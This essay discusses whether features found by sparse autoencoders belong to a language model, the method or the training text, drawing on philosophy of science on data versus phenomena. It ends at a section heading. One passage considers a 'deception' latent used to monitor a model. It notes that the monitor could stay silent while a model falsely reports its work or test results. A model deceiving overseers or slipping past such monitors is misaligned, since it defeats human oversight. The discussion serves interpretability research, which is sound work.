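# Data, phenomena, and whether dictionary features belong to the network or to the method

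## What is a dictionary feature, and why is it doubtful whose property it is?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger neural network into simpler parts. Each part has a direction in the larger network's activity and, once someone has studied it, a label such as "Arabic script" or "text in base64" (a code that writes files as strings of letters and digits). Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary, and the things that the labels name its features. The method spread quickly after 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks to try to explain how they produce their outputs. However, some of the features change when researchers change the number of directions, the random numbers that training starts from, or the text they run through the larger network,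 even though the larger network stays the same.

Philosophers of science have discussed this kind of difficulty with other instruments. James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data, the records an apparatus produces on a particular occasion, from the stable phenomena scientists infer from them. Ian Hacking argued that experimenters create some phenomena, in the sense that the pure effect does not exist until someone builds the apparatus. Whether either idea fits an SAE depends on what an SAE does.

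### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the activation passed from one layer to the next has 768 entries. Later layers work from these vectors, so the vectors must contain, in some form, whatever the model has computed about the passage by that point.

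Most entries, or neurons, do not stand for a single thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that the length of the activation along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that the vectors of concepts present together add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". As evidence for the hypothesis, researchers can often read a concept off an activation with a linear classifier, and can often change a model's behaviour by adding a direction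 to its activations. There are also counterexamples, such as concepts that occupy several dimensions at once, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably uses far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features are each present (1) or absent (0) independently, with probability p of being present, and both are stored in the single number h = f1 − f2. A positive h means that the first is present, and a negative h that the second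 is. The reading fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². If each feature occurs on one token in a hundred, the reading fails on one token in ten thousand. If the number stored only the first feature, the second would be lost every time it occurred, on one token in a hundred. Sharing the number causes few errors because the features are rare. The reading must also be nonlinear, treating positive and negative values separately, because the best linear reading of h recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

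Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead to this arrangement. In one experiment, they trained tiny networks to compress 20 features into about 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the most important few and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks kept more of them, along overlapping directions. The experimenters had invented the 20 features, so they could check the result against a known list, which nobody has for a language model. Barez and colleagues also caution that neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable features from a network that has no superposition. A readable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network had packed its features in the way the method assumes.

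### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypotheses are right, and each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, then it might be possible to work out the list from many activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the works that introduced the method for language models, describes it as an attempt to "recover the network's features". The mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning, is older and comes from work on natural images and the visual cortex.

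The researchers run a large amount of text through the network and record the activation x at one chosen layer for every token. They then pass each x through the SAE.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero: z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc). The outcome z, the sparse code, has one number for each latent, and most of those numbers are zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. Each latent i has a direction d_i, and the rebuilt activation is x̂ = b_dec + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …, with a term for every latent that is not at zero.
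3. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets so as to lower the average of the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + …).

The left-hand term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the other is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the sum of the latents' values instead. The SAE could then halve every z and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. A later design, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values of z for each token.

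In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. In each SAE, between 35 and 44 latents were active on an average token.

The loss does not depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues point this out and count it as an advantage, because the effects on the network's output can then serve as an independent check. The loss also takes no account of what a latent means. A person or another language model labels a latent later, by reading the passages on which it is most active and proposing a description.

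Bricken and colleagues closely studied one latent that the description "Arabic script" fits well by any ordinary standard. Tokens in Arabic script make up 0.13 per cent of the text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Yet the latent does not respond to all Arabic script. In their random examples, it is at zero on five occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different latent is active on exactly those tokens.

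### One activation, two answers

The number of active features an SAE gives for an activation can depend on its dictionary, as an example in two dimensions shows. Let d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8) be directions of length 1. The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2·d3 and 1.2·d1 + 1.6·d2. Both descriptions are exact, so they have the same reconstruction error, zero. Leaving λ aside, the penalty is 2 for d3 alone and 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 for d1 and d2 together. An SAE whose dictionary contains d3 therefore tends to give one active feature, while an SAE with only d1 and d2 needs two to reconstruct the activation exactly.

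With all three directions in the dictionary, the activation has infinitely many exact descriptions. For any t between 0 and 2, the sum t·d3 + (1.2 − 0.6t)·d1 + (1.6 − 0.8t)·d2 gives (1.2, 1.6), at a penalty of 2.8 − 0.4t. Only the penalty singles out t = 2, where it is lowest, at 2. No dictionary could lower it further, because weights on directions of length 1 cannot add up to less than the length of the vector they build, which here is 2. So if this activation is common and there is a latent to spare, training can lower the penalty by turning that latent to point straight at the activation.

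Enforcing sparsity with a top-k rule instead gives a different pattern. If a top-k SAE has k = 1 and only d1 and d2, its best reconstruction is 1.6·d2, with a squared error of 1.44, so it would also benefit from adding d3. With k = 2, the two descriptions tie.

If d1 stands for "blue" and d2 for "square", then d3 stands for "blue square". Leask and colleagues use a similar case with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent every object with six latents, two of them active for each object. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The network may compute colour and shape separately, with the combinations coming from the penalty, or it may treat blue squares as a distinct kind. The activation vector is the same in both cases, and the linear representation hypothesis cannot be used to decide between them because, as Elhage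 and colleagues remark, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

### What the investigator sets

The directions come out of training, but training starts from choices that somebody has made:

- **Dictionary size.** For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. A larger dictionary often has several narrower latents where a smaller one had a single broad one, which is known as feature splitting.
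- **Sparsity**, through λ or k. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k.
- **Architecture.** Besides the two designs above there are SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each latent, and SAEs that share out a budget of active latents over a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can have more than a simple one.
- **Seed**, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Changing it alone changes part of the dictionary.
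- **Training text.** Leask and colleagues used 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A pattern that never occurs in the text leaves no activations to learn from.

Nothing in the network determines any of these. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a measure of quality that would identify the best dictionary, but found none that satisfied them. They instead used a combination of reconstruction error, how many latents were active and how often, results on toy models, and whether the features seemed interpretable to a person. That last test is reasonable if the aim is a dictionary that people can use, but it means that a human sense of what makes a good feature influenced the choice of the method whose features then turned out to make sense.

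### What "feature" has meant

Some of the doubt about ownership arises because the meaning of "feature" has shifted a good deal. In 2022, before SAEs were in general use on language models, Elhage and colleagues started from properties of the input to which neurons respond, such as a curve or a dog's snout in an image, and found the term hard to define. They considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, since the properties of interest seem to be basic ones that recur across models. The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude anything a network discovered before people had a concept for it. The third, which they kept in mind for the rest of the work without being strongly committed to it, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron of its own.

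Under that third definition, whether a feature belongs to a small network depends on what some larger network would do, and the larger network may not exist. So nobody could establish that the small network has the feature by inspecting the small network alone.

A year later, Bricken and colleagues used "feature" for the directions themselves, as the basic set from which more complex directions are built. Barez and colleagues also place features in activation space, but they allow shapes other than straight lines and require that a feature predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Leask and colleagues reserve "feature" for an interpretable property of the input that the model computes, and call the SAE's unit a latent.

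Their separation is worth keeping, but it needs a third term between the two. A latent is one unit of one trained SAE, and anyone can confirm that it exists by opening the file. A dictionary feature is what people take that latent to stand for, such as Arabic script. A network feature would be a property that the network itself represents or uses, regardless of which method, if any, someone applies to it. To get from a latent to a dictionary feature, people label the latent, and they can test the label on further examples. The doubtful step is inferring a network feature from a dictionary feature.

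In 2023 there was a fairly widespread hope that an SAE with a large enough dictionary would identify a network's true features. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it would probably have fewer "true features" (the quotation marks are theirs), so that even a small dictionary might cover them all. Leask and colleagues later spelled out the conjecture and said that such a set of features would have to be unique, complete, and made of units that do not break down further. They doubt that SAEs find one. Bricken and colleagues had not committed to the strong version of the conjecture. They asked whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and left the question open, though they leaned towards the former because they had found similar features in two networks that they trained separately.

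### Three candidate owners

Take a latent that is active on base64 and hardly anywhere else. What is its dictionary feature a feature of?

The feature may belong to the network. If so, the network computes whether a token is part of a base64 string, later layers use the result, and the SAE has found the direction that represents it. Other methods should find the same direction, which would exist even if no one had trained an SAE.

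The feature may belong to the training text. Base64 looks so unlike ordinary prose that almost any procedure for turning tokens into vectors would put it in a region of its own, and an SAE would then be likely to assign a latent to that region. The latent would reflect a regularity in what people write that passed through the network without being used for anything in particular. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results.

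The feature may instead belong to the method, as d3 could in the example above. In that case, the direction is in the dictionary because including it lowers the penalty, given that dictionary size and random start. The usual tests may not detect this. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

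The three accounts can also all be true at once. Networks learn from text, so a regularity in the text may have become a property of the network. A "blue square" latent might combine two directions that the network uses because the penalty favors combining them, and the penalty might favor this only because the text mentions blue squares so often. The question may then be how much the network, the method and the text each contribute to such a latent, rather than which one it belongs to.

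The answer matters little for base64, but it matters more for a latent labelled "deception". Bricken and colleagues had in mind from the start that features could be used to monitor a network, and a company might track this latent while a model works and stop the model when the value passes a threshold. The label would come from the passages on which the latent was most active, which might well be crime novels, reports of fraud trials and advice about scams.

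If the feature belongs to the network, and the network uses it when misleading someone, a low activation is some evidence that the model is being honest. If it belongs to the text, the latent tracks writing about deception, so it will be active when a customer asks how to recognise a forged invoice and may well stay at zero while the model gives a false account of its own work in technical prose. If the method is responsible, a second team using another seed or dictionary size might find no such latent, or several narrow ones.

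A latent that is usually active on the right inputs can still be inactive on important ones. Barez and colleagues describe how a general latent, say for words that start with S, can fail to be active on the word "short" because a latent specific to "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A general "deception" latent could likewise be inactive on false claims about test results, and the monitor would show nothing unusual. Deleting the latent's direction from the activations may also fail to make the model honest, because the model may represent deception in other ways. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a direction that changes how willing a model is to refuse requests, but that this does not show the model has no other representation of refusal.

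## How do data differ from phenomena, and who decides which patterns are phenomena?

When one dictionary contains a feature that another lacks, we can ask how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the method used to study it. Scientists face the same kind of question with every instrument. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) offers useful terms for asking it by distinguishing data from phenomena. Its examples of data include photographs, thermometer readings and error rates, while its phenomena include the melting point of lead and the decay of the proton. People can usually observe data simply by looking, but they can seldom observe phenomena this way.

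Bogen and Woodward drew the distinction as part of an attack on the view, shared by many philosophers of science, that theories explain and predict what people observe. They hold that theories explain phenomena and seldom explain data. Data are evidence for claims about phenomena, and those claims are evidence for theories.

### The melting point of lead

The philosopher Ernest Nagel classed the law that lead melts at 327 degrees Celsius as a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward reply that nobody observes this melting point. In the method they describe, an experimenter puts powdered lead in a very thin tube with a temperature sensor fixed to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. Repeated measurements of the same sample differ a little because the sensor is never at quite the same temperature as the lead and the experimenter may notice the change slightly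 late.

In an invented example, an experimenter measures a melting point five times and gets 327.2, 327.9, 327.4, 327.6 and 327.4. The experimenter reports the mean, 327.5, as the melting point, even though no reading equals it. The readings differ from the mean by −0.3, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.28. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives about 0.26, the typical error of a single reading. Dividing again by √5 gives about 0.12, the standard error of the mean, so the experimenter reports 327.5 ± 0.12.

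This calculation gives a good estimate only if the causes of error act independently, are roughly equal in size, push the reading up as often as down, and add together. The five readings do not guarantee any of this. If the thermometer always read two degrees too high, the mean would be 329.5, but the standard error would still be 0.12.

A theory of how lead atoms bind might explain why lead melts at about 327.5 degrees. It could not explain why the second reading was 327.9, because that reading also depended on the purity of the sample, the thermometer, the experimenter's attention and much else. Woodward later expressed this as d_i = f(M, u_i), where d_i is reading number i, M is the melting point, and u_i stands for everything else that affected that reading. M stays the same from one reading to the next while u_i changes. In the simplest case the reading is just M + u_i, and averaging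 the readings gives a good estimate of M because the u's tend to cancel. A theory of lead can supply M, but explaining the second reading would also require u_2 and the function f, which are specific to that experiment.

The melting point does still explain the readings in one sense. Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion*, imagines someone asking why a series of readings averaged 326.43 degrees and not, say, 370. "Because lead melts at about 327.46 degrees" is a good answer. Bogen and Woodward had already accepted in a footnote that one can explain data by naming a phenomenon as one cause among many. They think theories rarely provide a systematic explanation of data, one that shows in detail how an outcome depends on stated factors and covers many different cases. Their example of a systematic explanation is the derivation of the gas laws from assumptions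 about the velocities and collisions of molecules. So Apel's point counts against the slogan that phenomena do not explain data, but not against the more careful claim in the footnote.

### A hundred photographs out of 290,000

Averaging readings is an unusually simple way to get from data to a phenomenon. The discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973 is more typical of modern physics, and Bogen and Woodward return to it repeatedly. The weak force is one of the four fundamental forces. Weinberg and Salam's theory, which unified it with electromagnetism, predicted a kind of interaction that earlier theories did not.

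Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of neutrinos through a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which electrically charged particles leave visible tracks. Neutrinos have no charge and leave no tracks, but when one strikes a proton or neutron in the liquid, the collision produces a shower of other particles that do. In the kind of interaction already known, the neutrino also turns into a muon, a charged particle that leaves a long straight track. In a neutral-current interaction the neutrino remains a neutrino, so the photograph shows a shower without a muon. The group took about 290,000 photographs and counted roughly 100 as evidence for neutral currents.

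At NAL, an American laboratory, physicists used electronic particle detectors, so their data were records of electrical discharges. In the crucial run, they interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence for neutral currents. These records look nothing like the photographs, but both were evidence for the same phenomenon.

Bogen and Woodward use neutral currents to explain how data differ from phenomena. Neutral currents result from a few causes that come together in many settings. They occur at a low but calculable rate whenever neutrinos strike protons or neutrons, and also in many kinds of radioactive decay, whether or not a physicist is present. A photograph that helps detect them can be produced in only a few laboratories. It depends on the beam, the shielding, the size of the chamber, the liquid, the developing of the film and the timing of the camera. Bogen and Woodward call data idiosyncratic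 because they depend on such particular conditions. They expect a phenomenon to have stable, repeatable characteristics that people can detect by several procedures, which may yield quite different data.

Data are idiosyncratic partly because investigators need records that they can see, collect in sufficient numbers and classify reliably. Producing such records of neutrinos takes a lot of equipment, because most neutrinos pass straight through the earth. Some of the physicists at first preferred to look for neutrinos scattering off electrons, a simpler and better understood interaction. But it was so rare that it would have produced too few records for a statistical argument, so they turned to collisions with protons and neutrons, which were messier but far more frequent.

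Bogen and Woodward hold that phenomena belong "to the natural order itself" and do not depend on how people describe them. Hacking, by contrast, held that physicists manufacture most of the phenomena they study. Bogen and Woodward admit that some cases are borderline between data and phenomena, and they do not try to say what kind of thing a phenomenon is. Their examples include objects, events, processes and states.

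Footnote 16 of the article gives the most important test for an instrument whose results vary. We have grounds to suspect that an alleged phenomenon is an artifact if it can be detected only from one very specialised body of data, or if its characteristics vary greatly with the details of the detection procedure. The footnote's example is the psychology of the frontal lobes. If these parts of the brain have a distinctive function, damage to them should show up in many different tests and problem-solving tasks. An impairment that appeared in only one card-sorting test would look like an artifact of that test.

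The test in the footnote gives grounds only for suspicion, because a real phenomenon may be detectable in only one way until someone builds a second instrument. Agreement between procedures can also mislead if the procedures share a fault. Two thermometers that a manufacturer has adjusted to the same wrong standard will give the same wrong melting point for lead. Variation is grounds for suspicion only if it comes from the procedure. Lead melts at a different temperature under very high pressure, but that is a fact about lead, and a second thermometer would confirm it.

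### How to trust data that nobody can explain

Bogen and Woodward describe cases in which investigators established that their data were reliable without explaining how the data came about. They use these cases to address the worry that, if theories do not explain data, there may be no way to know that the data are reliable. A physicist, for example, might seem to need to know how a photograph came about before taking it as evidence.

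The main threat to the CERN result came from neutrons. Neutrinos from the beam also struck the surrounding equipment and knocked neutrons out of it. A neutron has no charge, so it entered the chamber without leaving a track. When it hit something, it produced a shower without a muon, as a neutral current does. Nobody could calculate how many such neutrons there were, because that required measurements of the beam and the equipment that the group did not have, and a theory of the strong force that did not yet exist.

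The group dealt with the problem in two other ways. Some members simulated the neutron background under various assumptions, none of which they fully trusted, and found that the results agreed well enough to put an upper limit on the background. Others looked at where in the chamber the events occurred. Neutrons should seldom get far into the liquid, so the showers they cause should cluster near the walls, but the candidate events occurred fairly evenly through most of the chamber. The group could conclude that neutrons did not account for all the candidates, which was enough, even though neither argument ruled out a neutron in any particular photograph, such as the thirty-eighth.

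Keeping a confounding cause out is often better still. Physicists who wanted to measure neutrinos from the sun buried a tank of cleaning fluid a mile under the Black Hills of South Dakota and counted the radioactive argon atoms that neutrinos produced in it. Cosmic rays also produce argon, and at the surface they would have produced far too much to correct for by calculation. The rock blocked most of the cosmic rays, so no one had to explain what those rays would have done.

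Investigators can also test an instrument by trying it out. In the 1920s, groups in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about whether carbon and other elements emit protons when bombarded with alpha particles. Both relied on people who watched a screen through a microscope and counted faint flashes. The Cambridge group found that the Vienna observers kept reporting flashes they took to be protons even when the supposed source was completely shielded. That was enough to discredit the counts, although nobody could say what was happening in the observers' eyes or minds. Someone who suspects that a structure in a stained tissue sample comes from the stain can likewise try a different stain or look at an unstained sample, without knowing the chemistry involved. Investigators can also calibrate an apparatus by first checking whether it reproduces a phenomenon whose characteristics they already know.

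Selecting and processing data seldom requires explaining them either. At bubble chambers, people with little training in physics often picked out the promising photographs, and computer programs fitted paths to the tracks. Researchers can also judge whether a result replicates without explaining the data. Parapsychologists have accumulated data that they take to be evidence of telepathy, and some of their defenders complain that critics offer no unified explanation of these data. Bogen and Woodward think the critics don't need one, because there is no phenomenon to explain until a well-controlled experiment establishes telepathy. The critics point out that the experiments do not rule out fraud or unconscious cues, that other investigators cannot reliably repeat the results, and that the effect weakens as the measurements become more sensitive.

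Theory does help in some of these inferences from data to phenomena. The CERN group had theoretical reasons to expect neutrons to stay near the walls, and without the theory of Weinberg and Salam far fewer people would have been looking for showers without muons. Woodward later restated the distinction in a way that allows for this, writing the inference as evidence + substantive empirical assumptions → conclusion. For lead, the evidence is the five readings, and the conclusion is that lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.12 degrees. The assumptions are that the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the thermometer is not consistently off. They are substantive because they go beyond the data and could be false.

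### Every data set is a pattern plus a remainder

The philosopher James McAllister has been the most persistent critic of this account. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, McAllister (1997) starts from the idea that scientists detect phenomena by finding patterns in data. He finds support for it in Woodward's own writings, which compare detecting a phenomenon to picking out a signal in noise. He objects that any data set contains infinitely many patterns, because one can subtract any pattern, including a simple and regular one, and treat the data as the sum of that pattern and a remainder. He calls the remainder noise, by which he means only the arithmetical difference and not an error anyone made.

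Suppose someone measures the temperature of a tank once an hour, starting at t = 0, and gets 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6. One could describe these numbers as a straight line, 2.75 + 0.5t, with remainders that alternate between −0.75 and +0.75. One could also count the alternation as part of the pattern, which leaves no remainder. Or one could describe the numbers as a constant temperature of 4, with mostly larger remainders, or as a fifth-degree polynomial, a more complicated curve that passes through all six points.

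| Pattern | Largest remainder | Value at t = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant temperature of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Line, 2.75 + 0.5t | 0.75 | 5.75 |
| Same line, alternately lowered and raised by 0.75 | 0 | 5 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 0 | 53 |

McAllister considers several ways to decide which patterns in the data correspond to phenomena, and finds a problem with each. Woodward had described the right patterns as stable, fairly simple and recurrent, but infinitely many patterns have each of these properties if there is no limit on the remainder. An investigator could set a limit, but that choice would then determine which phenomena there are. A limit of zero would pick out the pattern that reproduces every reading, which is the same as the data themselves. The right patterns can't be defined as those that a good theory explains, because Bogen and Woodward introduced phenomena to say what theories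 explain. Defining them as the patterns that phenomena cause doesn't help someone who does not yet know what phenomena there are.

McAllister concludes that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena. On his view, the readings for lead fit a horizontal line representing a constant melting point, but they fit equally well any number of curves on which the melting point varies with some other quantity. One scientist may study the approximate constancy while another studies how the melting point depends on air pressure or a magnetic field, and neither has a better claim to have found the real phenomenon. McAllister makes the same point about Kepler and Newton, who chose different aspects of the same planetary motions to explain. Kepler took the phenomenon to be elliptical orbits with a certain amount of noise. Newton took it to be slightly different curves with less noise, because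 the planets also attract one another.

His view later became more radical. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure*, McAllister (2009) argues that every pattern in every data set is evidence of some structure in the world. He reasons that the world causes the whole of each reading, so something in the world must cause each part of it, including any pattern. He concludes that, since data sets contain all possible patterns, the world contains all possible structures, and he calls such a world "radically polymorphous". On this view, which structures exist no longer depends on the investigator, and "phenomenon" is just an honorary title for whichever structure a research project is about.

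The best evidence for this comes from data sets in which scientists find several patterns. Measurements of microwave radiation from the sky contain a uniform background at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which cosmologists trace to the separation of matter and radiation in the early universe. They also contain a difference of a few thousandths of a degree between opposite halves of the sky, caused by the earth's motion, and irregular fluctuations of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, from which cosmologists infer that the universe is flat. A scientist studying one of these patterns treats the others as part of the noise. McAllister uses this case to argue against Woodward's suggestion that a pattern does not correspond to a phenomenon if the noise left after subtracting it is not random. Subtracting the small fluctuations leaves the much larger effect of the earth's motion, which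 is not random, yet no cosmologist takes this as a reason to doubt the fluctuations.

He is right about this. The straight line in the tank example also leaves a remainder that is obviously not random. That remainder suggests that something besides the warming is going on, but it doesn't cast doubt on the warming itself. However, the microwave case does not show that all patterns have equal standing. Cosmologists accept each of those patterns because they can connect it with a particular physical process, which nobody can do for most of the infinitely many others. McAllister replies that science is incomplete, and that the pattern is itself evidence that the process exists.

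The weak step is the inference from arithmetic to causes. The five lead readings are the sum of the series 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and the series 227.2, 127.9, 27.4, −72.4, −172.6, but this does not show that something in the laboratory rose by a hundred degrees from one reading to the next while something else fell to compensate. A person who weighs 70 kilograms also weighs 90 minus 20, but nothing is reducing their weight by 20 kilograms. The world causes the whole of each reading, but there need not be a separate cause for every term in every sum that gives the right total.

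### Interests and assumptions

Woodward answers the earlier objection that investigators stipulate the phenomena. He replies that their interests determine which question they ask, such as what the melting point of lead is at normal pressure or how it changes with pressure, but not the answer. Getting from data to an answer requires empirical assumptions, which are true or false regardless of what anyone prefers.

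Suppose the technician measures the tank's temperature with two sensors, used in turn. One sensor may read 1.5 degrees higher than the other, in which case the tank is warming by half a degree an hour and the sensors cause the alternation. Or the sensors may agree, and the tank itself may warm and cool as a heater switches on and off. The six readings fit both accounts equally well, but the technician can decide between them by reversing the order of the sensors from the seventh reading on. If the tank's temperature is alternating, the reversal should make no difference, and the next two readings should be 5 and 7. If the sensors cause the alternation, the readings should be 6.5 and 5.5.

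The technician is free to study the trend, the alternation or both. But her choice cannot make the sensors agree, and if she wrongly assumes that they do, she will report a fluctuation in the tank that does not exist. McAllister's account has trouble describing this mistake, because it counts whichever pattern she designates as a phenomenon, and she designated the alternation. Perhaps he could say that she was wrong about the cause of the phenomenon and not about the phenomenon itself. However, the cause was what was in doubt, and other people will want to know it before they buy a new heater.

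In the 2009 article, McAllister answers that empirical assumptions only move the problem to an earlier data set. The support for an assumption can only be a pattern that someone found in that earlier data set, which also contained infinitely many other patterns. For example, someone might assume that an element's melting point depends only on its atomic number, and so look for a horizontal line in the readings for lead. But the evidence for that assumption is another horizontal line, in data about other samples.

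This is correct as a point about justification. The technician who swaps the sensors also assumes that the heater did not change its rhythm at the moment of the swap, and if challenged she would have to cite other observations. No chain of such answers ends in data that need no interpretation. However, it does not follow that the assumptions are stipulations. To deny her conclusion, someone would have to suppose that the heater changed its rhythm just as she swapped the sensors, and after ten swaps, that it had done so ten times. They can go on supposing this, but it becomes less plausible with each swap, whereas a stipulation can be kept whatever the swaps show.

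McAllister could insist that this concerns only how investigators come to believe that a pattern corresponds to a phenomenon, whereas he asked how the patterns that correspond to phenomena differ from the others. But Woodward's formula, d_i = f(M, u_i), suggests an answer. The mean of the readings depends on M. Replacing the lead with tin, which melts at about 232 degrees, lowers the mean by almost a hundred degrees. Replacing one good thermometer with another changes only the u's and hardly moves the mean. By contrast, an alternation due to the sensors would survive a change of tank and disappear with a change of sensor. The patterns therefore differ in what they depend on, and they would differ even if nobody had checked. Someone who examined only the numbers in one data set could not find this difference, because it is not a difference in the patterns' shape.

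McAllister does impose this restriction, arguing that data are our only access to the world and that any criterion must therefore refer only to properties of the patterns and their noise. The premise is plausible, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If an investigator swaps the sensors in an experiment, the readings are still data, but they are informative because she knows what she changed, and a list of the readings doesn't include that knowledge.

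### Are phenomena patterns in data at all?

The dispute so far has assumed that phenomena correspond to patterns in data, as the melting point corresponds to a horizontal line. Glymour (2000), in *Data And Phenomena*, argues that if so, the distinction between data and phenomena is unnecessary, and that McAllister and Bogen and Woodward are equally mistaken in thinking we need it. In Apel's reconstruction, the argument is that statisticians already distinguish between a sample and the population it comes from. The mean of five readings describes the sample, and the melting point is the corresponding value for all the lead there is. "Data" and "phenomena" would then just be new names for the two sides of that distinction.

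Apel defends the distinction between data and phenomena by denying that phenomena are patterns in data. In 1995, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported a planet orbiting the star 51 Pegasi. Their data were measurements of how fast the star moves towards or away from the earth, and the pattern was a regular rise and fall. The phenomenon that interested astronomers was the planet, whose gravity pulls the star back and forth. A planet is neither a pattern in data nor a population mean. The same rise and fall could have come from the star pulsating or from spots rotating across its surface, and Mayor and Queloz had to consider both. Other methods, such as measuring the star's brightness, would have found the planet through different patterns.

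The example of neutral currents supports him, since nobody would call a neutral current a statistic. His argument also implies that scientists cannot work out how many phenomena there are by counting the patterns in a data set. If they infer phenomena as the causes of patterns, one planet may cause several patterns, and a given pattern may have several possible causes.

Apel's own proposal gives scientists a different role than McAllister's does. For Apel, scientists call something a phenomenon when they have good reasons to accept that it exists or occurs, and when it can serve as evidence for further claims or call for an explanation. The planet was a hypothesis at first and became a phenomenon once the evidence was strong enough, so the status depends on context. But it changed because the astronomers became more confident. If they had been wrong, they would have had to withdraw the claim,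 and there would have been no planet to explain. A Kantian might take a middle position and say that scientists neither find phenomena ready-made nor invent them, because the concepts they bring to the data partly constitute what they infer.

### Can a criterion pick out the real patterns?

Philosophers have also looked for a general test of which patterns are real. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, examines the two best-known proposals. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1991 that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than an item-by-item transcription of the data. He also required that the pattern be projectable, meaning that people can use it to predict further observations better than by chance. Dennett accepted that several patterns in the same data, with different amounts of noise, might pass.

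In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test. They kept both of Dennett's conditions but measured economy by logical depth (roughly, the amount of computation needed to recover a pattern from its shortest description). They also required that no physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

McAllister objects that judging what is "physically possible" relies on current physics, and so presupposes knowledge of the world's structure that the test was supposed to help people acquire. He also reads the added condition as allowing at most one real pattern in each data set, which contradicts scientific practice. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in a single data set on the height of the sea. Measured against a frame fixed to the solid earth, the surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator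 than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because mass is unevenly distributed inside the earth, and about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of tides, currents, winds and other local causes. It would be odd to call only one of these patterns real.

Projectability looks more promising, as the tank example shows. The fifth-degree polynomial fits the six readings perfectly but gives 53 for the seventh. If the seventh reading is 5.1, most people would say the polynomial has failed. McAllister says the new data also contain the polynomial, only with more noise than before. This is true on his definition, by which every data set contains every pattern. To call the polynomial unreal, one would have to set a threshold for noise, and he regards any such threshold as arbitrary.

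This conclusion depends mostly on the definition of "contains". If a data set can "contain" a pattern that misses a reading by almost 48 degrees, then we say nothing about the data when we say that it contains a pattern, and it is hard to see how containing one could be evidence of anything. The exact point at which a prediction becomes bad may well be arbitrary, but some predictions are still bad, just as some men are bald even though the exact number of hairs a man must lose to be bald is arbitrary.

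His argument against economy of description is better. Suppose a structure A in the world produces a pattern P in some data, nothing produces another pattern Q, and P gives the shortest description of the data. The noise comes from causes unrelated to A, so someone could in principle rearrange those causes until Q gave a shorter description than P. A would still be producing P, but by the test of economy, Q would now count as real and P would not. How well a pattern compresses a data set therefore depends partly on accidents of that data set.

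The example succeeds against any test of a single data set. But it does so by keeping A fixed while the surrounding causes change, and A produces P throughout. Q did well only under the one arrangement of the noise designed to favour it, and a different arrangement would reveal this. Bogen and Woodward call for this kind of variation in their sixteenth footnote. For a dictionary, it would include varying the seed, the dictionary size and the training text.

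## Do instruments create phenomena, and how does a created effect differ from an artifact?

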